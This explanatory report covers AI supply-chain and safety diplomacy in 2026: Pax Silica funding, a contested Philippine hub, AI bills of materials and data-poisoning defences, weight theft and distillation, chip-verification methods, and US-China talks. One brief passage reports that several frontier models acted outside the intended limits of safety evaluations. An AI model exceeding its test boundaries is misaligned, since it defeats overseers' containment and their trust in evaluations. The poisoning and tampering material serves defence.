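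Even the full amount would be small for the chip industry, where an advanced factory costs around $20 billion, eighty times as much. The fund could do far more for minerals, where the sums are smaller and investors worry mainly about the price. In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, Bean argues for American money and guaranteed purchases, using gallium as his example.

A purchase guarantee protects a refinery against price cuts by Chinese competitors. If a company builds a gallium refinery outside China and Chinese producers then cut their prices below its costs, its customers leave and the refinery closes, after which the price can rise again. Investors know this, so they may not build the refinery. In an invented example, a refinery makes 50 tonnes a year and has to charge $700 a kilogram to cover its costs, while the market price is $400. A government that guaranteed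 the $700 price would pay the $300 difference on each kilogram, or $15 million a year. If China stopped its exports and the market price rose above $700, the government would pay nothing. At $15 million a year, $250 million could keep a refinery open for years, but it would buy only a small part of a chip factory.

Governments can make such a deal without a 25-member group. In October 2025, two months before Pax Silica began, the United States, Japan and Australia agreed to support a gallium plant in Western Australia. A larger group could still help by finding more buyers, since each government pays less when several share a guarantee.

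### The hub in the Philippines

The most contested project is a 4,000-acre (about 1,600-hectare) industrial hub in New Clark City, north of Manila. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026, and the hub is meant to host chip production, other advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) compares its size to 3,000 football fields.

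Supporters see a chance for the Philippines to do more profitable work. The country already assembles and tests chips and exports large amounts of nickel, but the most valuable steps take place elsewhere. Foreign factories could bring skills as well as jobs. The trade ministry has said the companies would have to pay for the social costs of their projects without extra subsidies.

Opponents expect the benefits to go abroad. Farmers' and fishers' organisations say that the hub and the surrounding economic corridor would take land and displace communities. Environmental groups point to the water and electricity that chip factories and data centres use. A coalition of scientists and technologists fears that the country will supply raw minerals while the better-paid work stays elsewhere. Activists also say that the hub could become a target in a war. The outcome will depend partly on contracts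 that the public has not seen.

The zone's legal status made the dispute worse. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency that develops former military bases said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson later declined to explain the discrepancy. Both governments may be describing the same request, since legal terms meant to reassure investors can look like a loss of sovereignty to the host country.

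People protested outside the American embassy in Manila in August. Tens of thousands had joined protests against the hub by mid-November, when Southeast Asian leaders held a summit in the Philippines and the founders of Pax Silica met in San Francisco. Police arrested many of the protesters. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, claimed that the number of such prisoners in the Philippines rose from 551 to 857 in one day.

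The protests matter to the supply chain as well as to local politics, because a factory needs decades of stable operation to repay its cost. A hub that a later government might cancel is therefore a poor alternative to Taiwan. Neither the Philippines nor Panama signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, although they host the group's best-known physical projects.

| Project | Money | Status in late 2026 |
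|---|---|---|
| Pax Pass, or Silicon Highway | Up to $50 million proposed | Applications closed in August; no verified award |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million proposed | No verified spending |
| Philippine hub | Mainly foreign investment expected | Planned, with protests and a legal dispute |
| Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University | No separate sum announced | Launched in June |

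### Who checks the spending

Helberg has called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". Members can start a project without waiting for 25 governments to agree. But Pax Silica has no permanent secretariat to keep records, publish accounts and answer questions, and it gives outsiders few other ways to follow its work.

The US Congress may supply some oversight. Senators on the committee that approves spending have asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, according to Bureaucracy Times. The request is in a document explaining the committee's views on the 2027 budget, so it is not yet a confirmed legal duty. A general strategy also would not necessarily show who received money or what they did with it. A short public list of projects, with the amount promised, the amount paid and the results for each, would be much more useful, and legislators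 in partner countries could use it too.

### China's objection and the answer to it

The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but Chinese officials treated it as aimed at their country. On 16 November the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive American companies of customers, because AI depends on shared software, factories in many countries and varied markets.

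The signatories have not answered this point by point. Helberg argues more generally, in Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*, that the members "say no to weaponised dependency", meaning that no country should be able to use its control of a supply as a threat. The founding declaration also supports "reducing excessive dependencies", which need not mean ending all trade with China.

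The criticism that Pax Silica is exclusive is partly right. The United States decides whom to invite and has not published the standard it uses to judge partners "trusted". But the group has more than tripled in size, and its members can still work with China. Kazakhstan and Singapore, for instance, belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO.

China's economic argument is stronger. A second source of supply usually costs more than the cheapest one, or buyers would already use it. In the gallium example, the extra cost was $15 million a year, which is wasted if Chinese supply never stops. But if a cut-off would cost the buyers $1 billion, the guarantee pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 1.5% a year. China has already banned gallium exports to the United States once, so Chinese officials would struggle to argue that the risk is imaginary.

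Chinese companies make the same calculation. Each new American restriction on chips gives them another reason to pay more for domestic ones, so Chinese chipmakers get the guaranteed customers that a gallium refinery outside China lacks.

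## How the data, software and weights inside AI systems are protected

Few developers make every part of an AI system themselves. They download training data, pretrained models and code libraries, any of which can be faulty when it arrives or become faulty after an update. Customs officers who inspect a shipment of servers can't tell whether someone has tampered with the model that will run on them. National cyber agencies have written most of the international guidance on this digital supply chain. Their most concrete proposal is a bill of materials for AI, which lists a system's data, models and software components.

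### Who signed the guidance

Government agencies published four joint guides between May 2025 and July 2026. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies, covers training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published a guide to supply chain risks that October. Seven foreign agencies joined it for an expanded version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, also published. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) listed what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It had outlined the idea a year earlier in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), available from Germany's BSI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partners then updated the equivalent list for all software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill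 of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

| Guide | Date | Countries whose agencies signed | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | May 2025 | United States, Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Record where data came from and check it for changes |
| Supply chain risks | March 2026 | Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Test data and models before use, and require a bill of materials |
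| Bill of materials for AI | 12 May 2026 | The seven G7 countries, with the European Commission | Record 50 items about the system and its parts |
| Bill of materials for all software | 29 July 2026 | United States, Australia, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia, South Korea | Issue a new list with each version, and mark missing information |

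All four guides are voluntary, and only the United States signed all of them. No Chinese agency signed any, although Chinese companies release many of the models that developers elsewhere build on. A British or Japanese buyer may therefore need information from a developer whose government has not endorsed the guides.

### Data, models, libraries and updates

Training data can contain accidental errors, or someone may have altered it on purpose, which is called data poisoning. A model trained on poisoned data may perform worse overall or misbehave on a single subject. The agencies' first defence is to record where each dataset came from and who changed it. The publisher also provides a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and the user recalculates it after downloading to check that the file is the same. NCSC-NZ and its partners add that organisations should keep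 outside data on an isolated system until they have scanned it.

A matching hash, like the signature on a shipment's description, does not show that the content was right to begin with. Checking the content is much harder. The NSA and its partners concede that filtering malicious material out of web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor". One method they suggest is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to alter many of them. However, this also discards accurate material that happens to be rare.

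A pretrained model's file may contain ordinary malware that runs when someone opens it, or its weights may make the model behave badly. File formats that store only weights and cannot run code are a fairly good defence against the malware. The agencies recommend these formats wherever possible and say they rarely have significant downsides. But not everyone uses them, and in 2025 researchers still found malicious model files on popular sharing sites, whose security checks had missed them. For bad behaviour, the agencies can offer only partial defences, such as choosing reputable sources, testing each version before use and keeping a register of approved versions.

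Compromised code libraries are an older problem. In 2024, a compromised AI library secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' machines. The usual defences are to check signatures, scan for malware, give software as few permissions as possible and install security fixes. These can conflict, because installing an update immediately fixes known flaws but may make an organisation one of the first to receive a compromised version.

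Updates can also change a model's behaviour without an attack. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to retest a model whenever it learns from new data or user feedback, and to protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. They suggest that a slow decline in performance usually means the world has changed since training, whereas a sudden change is more likely to be an attack. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a patient attacker could also cause a slow decline by making small changes over several months.

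### Keeping weights from thieves

International guidance on protecting weights is older and less specific. Agencies from 16 countries endorsed the American and British guidelines on secure AI development, as ASIS International reported in *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2024 the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on deploying AI securely, according to NCSC-NZ (2024). SecurityWeek reported that the advice recommends protecting model weights, strictly controlling access, and running audits and simulated attacks. It applies to small firms with one model as well as to frontier developers, so it doesn't define how much protection is enough against a foreign intelligence service.

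A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. The report covered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. A company can use the levels to work out which attackers its defences would probably stop.

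*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods and know-how behind a model. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but know-how is also in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. The two lowest levels require little more than ordinary good practice. The two highest could involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need government help to reach them. Such measures would probably slow research, so a company in a close race is unlikely to adopt them alone.

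A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from a server, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately on their own models. In September 2026, three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and against the providers' terms of use. Their joint advisory (NSA, 2026) is one government's account, and it came out in the same month that Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel. Securing the weights would not prevent distillation, because the questions arrive through the same service that paying customers use.

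### A bill of materials for a hospital chatbot

Theft matters much less for an open-weight model, which anyone may download, but tampering still matters. In an invented example, a supplier sells a hospital a chatbot called WardHelp, which answers patients' questions and reads documents they upload. It runs on an open-weight model called Heron, which the supplier trained further on the hospital's past enquiries. The table shows an extract from WardHelp's bill of materials, arranged under the seven headings of the G7 list.

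| Heading | Fields in the G7 list | Extract for WardHelp |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Version 6, which the supplier signed on 2 November 2026 |
| Whole system | 9 | WardHelp 2.3; includes Heron and a document reader, PageReader 4.1; sends queries to the appointments database |
| Models | 13 | Heron 1.2; open weights; hash 7c1e…; sometimes invents drug doses |
| Datasets | 10 | 40,000 anonymised enquiries from patients; Heron's original training data withheld by its developer |
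| Infrastructure | 2 | Server software; link to a separate list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | Filters on questions and answers; link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Available 99.5% of the time; results of tests for resistance to manipulation |

A real list would be much longer and in a format that software can search. Suppose the makers of PageReader announce that a harmful document can take over any server running version 4.0 or 4.1. The hospital's security team searches the lists for its 60 software products and finds PageReader in WardHelp and in a program that sorts laboratory reports. The team turns off document uploads in both that afternoon. A few days later, the supplier delivers WardHelp 2.4 with a repaired PageReader and a new list. The team tests the new version and turns uploads back on.

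Without the lists, the hospital would have to ask every supplier and wait for answers. But the search works only if the lists are complete. PageReader might be a component of another component, so CISA and its partners want lists to cover every layer. They also recommend pairing lists with suppliers' security advisories, since a product may contain a faulty component but never use the faulty part. The team could then leave uploads on in the laboratory program if the supplier confirmed that the flaw did not affect that program.

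If Heron's developer discovers that a download site distributed an altered copy for two days, the hospital can compare the hash of its own copy with the correct hash. If they match, the hospital has the genuine file.

### What the list cannot reveal

Even a genuine copy of a model may have learned something dangerous from its training data. Suppose that Heron's training data included web pages claiming that a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner, when the combination can cause bleeding, and Heron now occasionally repeats this to patients. The bill of materials is still accurate, and the hash still matches because the developer's original model has the same fault. The bill of materials would look the same whether the pages were honest mistakes or someone had planted them.

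Testing is the only way to find such a fault before a patient does, but it may miss the fault. If the bad advice appears in one answer out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Questions about drug combinations would be more likely to find it, but the testers would have to think of that subject. The G7 group acknowledges that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" and wants organisations to connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities. Those tools mostly find known software flaws, so they would not catch the painkiller advice either.

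The list is useful again once someone has found the source of a fault. If researchers report that a public dataset contains the false pages, a hospital can look up which of its models were trained on that dataset. This hospital can't, because Heron's developer withheld the information.

### How complete the lists are

Many real models have the same gap. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, collected records of 2.9 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source tool to turn the public information about each into a bill of materials and score its completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69.

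| Information | Share of lists that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the model | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score makes the documentation look better than it is. Twenty of the 100 points are for four basic fields, such as the list's format and serial number, which every list had. Nearly all the lists also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who checked only whether the field was filled in would have missed the placeholders.

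However, the tool probably missed some information. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 lists, yet many developers describe intended uses on their models' pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. The figures for datasets and limitations could therefore be somewhat too low.

Among models that linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that did neither. The researchers treat this as an association, which probably arises because careful developers document everything more thoroughly. A hospital without the staff to investigate every model could use a linked paper and a named dataset as a first filter.

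The researchers generated the lists themselves, so the study measured what public information would allow, not how many developers publish their own lists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes growing interest among security specialists, though such interest often comes well before wide use. Its examples include work on open-source tools at OWASP, the software security group behind the tool in the study.

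Evidence that the lists make anyone safer is weaker still. CISA and its partners say that organisations with lists respond to new vulnerabilities significantly faster, but they give no measurements. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) extended SPDX, one of the two main formats for such lists, to cover AI. They checked the result against major regulations and six industrial uses, interviewed practitioners and carried out one industrial case study. This is good evidence that the format can hold the necessary information. Testing whether the lists help would require comparing how quickly organisations with and without them repair the same flaw.

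### Lists that go out of date

A list describes only one version of a system, and some AI services change every week. CISA and its partners say that each new version should come with a new list, and that authors should correct a list when they find an error. They admit that for cloud services this could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, so they suggest letting the customer's software fetch an up-to-date list automatically.

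That should work for the names and versions of components, which software can record as it assembles a product. It will work less well for a model's limitations, because someone has to retest the model to find out whether they have changed. The hospital has an advantage because its copy of Heron stays the same until the supplier replaces it, whereas a customer who rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to announce every change.

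The G7's choice of fields may go out of date too. France's cyber agency ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects the list to change as AI develops. The G7 group considered a field for how much a system can decide by itself but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. The omission already matters for agents. If WardHelp could cancel appointments as well as answer questions, an intruder could do far more damage, but the list has no specific field for recording that ability.

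### Training data that companies keep secret

Developers have several reasons to keep their training data secret. The choice of data may be a trade secret, some of the data may be personal, and a detailed account could help copyright owners sue. The G7 fields include where the data came from and whether any of it is under copyright, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a strong reason to leave those fields blank.

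The agencies don't expect developers to publish everything. Under the guidance from CISA and its partners, a supplier can share a list only with authorised recipients, but has to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld. It should also let recipients ask about security information it has removed. Recipients may treat the list as incomplete if it omits essential details about components. The NSA and its partners suggest that, instead of disclosing information, a developer could formally certify that its training data contained no known compromised material.

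Such a certificate is worth having, but it covers only tampering that somebody has noticed. Marking information as withheld is useful because the hospital can then compare Heron with a model whose developer names its datasets. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to require a bill of materials. A hospital can realistically do this when it pays a supplier, but Heron's developer gives the model away and may have no contract with the hospital, so it loses nothing by refusing to provide one.

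Legislators can demand more than a hospital can. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the G7 guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under the Act. Companies that already have to collect this information for a regulator have less reason to object to the cost of giving it to customers. If a summary named the main public datasets, the hospital could check whether Heron had learned from one that later proved faulty, but it could not use the summary to identify a few altered pages among billions.

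## How the three efforts depend on and obstruct one another

A bill of materials can show a hospital which model its chatbot runs, but not whether the model is safe enough for patients. To judge that, the hospital needs a test result for the same model and a limit to compare it with. Governments need the same three things on a larger scale, but they negotiate limits, tests and supply chain security mostly in separate meetings with different partners.

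Two texts from November 2026 start from the same idea but lead in different directions. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Five days later, the US State Department made the same point about the AI supply chain when it announced the San Francisco Declaration, Times of Oman reported.

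### From a threshold to a product in use

A risk threshold is of little use without an agreed test. In the invented example about chemistry problems, Institutes A and B first reported scores of 40% and 85% for the same model. If the developer had promised to withhold any model that scored above 50%, whether it had to withhold this one would have depended on which institute it chose. Even the later scores from a common method, 52% and 55%, were too close to 50% to show whether the model was over the limit. A usable threshold therefore has to name the test and state what happens when a score is too close to the limit to be conclusive.

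The test result applies only to the model that the evaluators tested, so it no longer holds if a supplier trains the model further or connects it to a payment system. The Network asks evaluators to record the model's version, and the G7's bill of materials has a field for its hash. If test reports also included the hash, a buyer could quickly check that the two documents describe the same model. But the hash would not cover tools and instructions that the supplier added later, so adding those would still require a new test.

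The last step of risk management is for a company to withhold a dangerous model, but this keeps the model out of use only as long as nobody steals its weights.

The steps depend on one another, so a weakness in one reduces the value of the others. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company has set its threshold low enough, a 50% chance that the test detects a model above it, and an 80% chance that the model in use is the one tested. If these are independent, the whole procedure works 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. Making the test ten points more reliable raises this to 43%, while ten extra points on the threshold raise it only to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the same gain in reliability always helps most at the weakest step. Different officials handle each step, and none of them is responsible for finding the weakest one.

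Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, lists the incidents of summer 2026. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations. American and Chinese companies therefore need more secure test environments, which is one of the few things their governments could discuss without first settling which country is ahead in AI.

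### Who belongs to which arrangement

Companies rather than governments fill in the OECD's reporting form, so the OECD column below shows which governments sponsor it through the G7.

| Government | Network | San Francisco Declaration | OECD reporting framework | Global Dialogue | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Sponsor | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Sponsors | Yes | No |
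| Australia, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Canada, France | Yes | No | Sponsors | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes | No | Sponsor | Takes part, but is not a UN member | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Germany, Italy | Only through the EU | No | Sponsors | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

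The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all belong to the Network and were among the original ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Of these six, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan also sponsor the OECD framework, and only the United States takes part in all five arrangements. China is not in the Network and has not signed the declaration. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the European Commission is expected to sign the declaration, which would raise the overlap to seven.

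The four Network members outside the declaration have different reasons for staying out, and France's are the best known. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France saw Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and as contrary to the EU's aim of relying less on foreign technology. Tao writes for a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in quarrels between Europe and the United States. But 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that some EU members worry that Washington's proposed rules are too broad.

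The absence of four signatories from the Network may be the more serious gap. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building some of the world's largest data centres. Its government has agreed to help protect the hardware but does not belong to the Network, which works out how to test the models running on it. The six governments that signed the declaration and belong to the Network could ask the declaration's proposed working group on AI security and resilience to adopt the Network's test methods. This would extend those methods to India, Israel and the Gulf without a new organisation.

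### One incident in three countries

None of these arrangements fully covers an incident that crosses several borders. In another invented case, a Californian company trains a frontier model in Texas on processors made in Taiwan. A firm in Nairobi rents the model over the internet to run an agent that checks a bank's accounts. The agent deletes payment records, and thousands of Kenyans cannot use their money for two days.

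No federal law required the company to have the model tested before release. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and that it's unclear whether this access will connect to CAISI's evaluations. The order also explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. In practice, the government has more influence than the order suggests. It held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer, and Welch calls the review "nominally" voluntary.

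The company may not have to tell anyone about the harm. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes such as more than $1 billion in damage. A two-day payments outage might not count. The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. Kenya belongs to the Network, but membership only gives its officials methods for testing a model and does not entitle them to a warning.

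Kenyan regulators can order the Nairobi firm to hand over its records, which show what the agent did. The developer's records, which are in the United States, might show that the developer saw the same fault in testing or that the agent had failed the same way for another customer. A Kenyan prosecutor could ask American authorities for those records, which usually takes months, and the bank could sue in an American court.

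The processors came from Taiwan, which has no seat in any of the five arrangements. Even a perfect record of the processors' movements would not explain why the agent deleted the payments, unless somebody had tampered with the hardware.

In a variation on this example, a company in Hangzhou trains the model on Taiwanese processors that it bought before the United States restricted their sale. The company publishes the weights, and the Nairobi firm runs its own copy.

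*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's system of mandatory registration and testing, which began with control of online information and now extends to companion chatbots and, increasingly, to agents. But China's main rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not necessarily cover a copy of a model running in Nairobi. Kenya also has no right to see the test results. China's counterpart to other countries' AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. The association is outside the Network, so Kenya can't get the results through the Network either.

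The developer might not learn of the incident unless the Nairobi firm reported it, because a downloaded model sends no data back to the developer. If the developer then found the fault, it could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies already in use.

Kenyan investigators could get evidence more easily in this case, though, because the logs are on a server in Nairobi and experts there can test the same weights. The investigators could not easily get the training records, because Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

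| Question | American developer, rented model | Chinese developer, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test before release? | No federal duty | The developer, if it serves the public in China |
| Who must tell Kenya? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Where are the agent's logs? | With the Nairobi firm, and partly with the developer | With the Nairobi firm |
| Who can demand the developer's test records? | American courts and regulators | Chinese authorities |
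| Can the developer stop the model? | Yes | No |

The second row shows the worst gap because it is the same in both cases and would be the easiest to fill. Participants in the Brookings meeting discussed efforts to get more companies to use the OECD's existing way of classifying incidents. If the Hiroshima reporting form also included a question on whether a company notifies the governments of countries where its models cause harm, companies would at least have to answer in public. That would help with the American developer but not with the Chinese one, whose government takes no part in the Hiroshima process.

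### How rivals could check an agreement

The United States and China would need more than incident reports if they ever agreed to limit what they build. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides such an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical methods of checking compliance. It assesses only whether each method is technically feasible, and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are probably harder.

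Much of the research starts with chips because inspectors can count them more easily than they can check promises about software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two stages. Inspectors first locate all the relevant chips, either by visiting sites and using governments' declarations or by watching the factories that make the chips. They then track the chips with security cameras or a mechanism inside each chip.

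The mechanism inside the chip could work by timing a reply. A trusted server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. But anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere undetected. By late 2025, Nvidia had built optional location software of this general kind for its customers. A version that could withstand a government determined to cheat is still only a proposal.

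Inspectors also need to know how many missing chips would matter. EU law presumes systemic risk when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and works at 40% of its capacity would take 10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 290,000 days, to reach that level. About 3,200 of these chips could therefore reach it in 90 days. If an inventory of a million chips missed only 0.5% of them, the 5,000 missing chips would be more than enough. With a limit of 10^27 operations, a cheat would have to hide about 320,000 chips and their power supply for the same 90 days, so a low limit is far harder to police than a high one. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover consumer graphics chips, which might provide another way to cheat.

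Supply chain security and risk management support each other here. Both ways of locating chips fail if smugglers can move the chips undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that export controls also make monitoring easier by concentrating computing power in fewer countries. Fewer governments then need to take part in an agreement.

In the longer run, export controls could have the opposite effect, because they encourage China to make its own chips in factories that foreign inspectors cannot enter. Neither country would readily trust a secret key that a company from the other had put in a chip. As the two supply chains develop separately, each government will know less about the other's hardware.

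A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. To find out, inspectors would need records of the chip's computations or tests of the finished model, but a government could present a harmless model for inspection while using another.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because everyone can examine the same file. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that they are a rare subject on which cooperation is technically verifiable and in both countries' interest. It proposes a working group of technical and policy experts that could later lead to shared standards for high-risk models. Testing open models requires no agreement between the two countries. The Network's members have tested them together, and CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

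| Method | What it could establish | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Declared chips are in place | Long experience from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Any inspection under an AI agreement |
| Location checks inside chips | A chip's rough position | Optional software | Protection against a hostile government |
| Limits on computing power | Whether anyone has enough hidden chips for a banned training run | Counting rules in the EU's AI Act | An inventory that rivals accept |
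| Tests of open weights | What a released model can do | Tests by several governments | Limits that the United States and China share |

Testing has advanced furthest on open-weight models, but those tests provide no information about the models that companies keep to themselves. Participants in the Brookings meeting noticed that Chinese developers were becoming less open under commercial pressure and releasing models in stages. If that continues, foreign testers will have less access to China's most advanced models.

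### When one effort gets in the way of another

The American government's caution about dangerous models has already clashed with its promise to share technology. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the hold on Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Speakers also said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. Delaying a risky model may still be right, but a government that does so without published criteria gives its partners a reason to buy elsewhere, possibly from developers whose models have had less testing.

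Pressure to choose sides could also damage the testing work. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the State Department drafted a letter in August 2026 to the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement. The draft told them to "choose deliberately" and warned that countries joining China's rival organisation, WAICO, would probably lose their place in the American coalition. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that each country has the right to choose its partners.

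Singapore would lose most from such a choice, since it belongs to both groups. It has also led part of every joint exercise in the Network. If the United States and China ever wanted to compare test methods through a third party, Singapore would be an obvious candidate, but the warning in the draft would make it less useful in that role.

The cargo scheme in Panama has a similar problem. An inspector would need its records of where AI chips come from and who has held them to verify an agreement. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised exclusive groupings when asked about the scheme in September. It also cites media comments that the project served a technological blockade of China. A government that takes this view will not accept the scheme's records as neutral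 evidence.

Security findings become harder to believe too. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, gives an example from each side. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Each concern may be genuine, but the other side can easily dismiss a reported flaw as trade policy when the government reporting it also wants its own industry to win.

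### Can rivalry and cooperation coexist?

Some critics think the American effort to hold China back will ruin any chance of cooperation on risk. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this approach could cause a conflict and upend progress towards a global framework for safe AI. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more narrowly that Washington could undermine talks about shared risks by asking for them while treating China's AI as a threat. Xiao therefore advises both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not having publicly set out an agenda for the talks.

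Sheehan, an American researcher, thinks that competition and limited safety talks are compatible. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks at home out of self-interest, and the two would meet to exchange methods and learn what the other is doing. Neither would have to trust the other or sign a binding agreement. They could discuss, for example, how to test whether a model can find new pathogens. Sheehan accepts that knowing how to test for a capability can also help someone build it, so he would mainly share techniques that improve safety much more than performance, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement.

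The events of autumn 2026 lend some support to Sheehan's view over the other. In September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American side kept chip export controls out of its talks with China about incident warnings. Five days later the two governments announced the warning channel, despite that month's dispute over distillation.

In November, against Xiao's advice, the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent and Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new restrictions, sat beside Trump at the talks. Even so, the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension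 of a ban on mineral exports to the United States was due to expire later that month. Neither government announced any progress on the incident channel.

The friendly tone in Shenzhen may have had little to do with safety. The economist Alicia García Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing blamed the new restrictions on divisions within the American administration, and so had good reason to stay close to Trump. All official AI talks between the two countries have taken place since the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, so nobody can tell how much more China would have offered without the controls.

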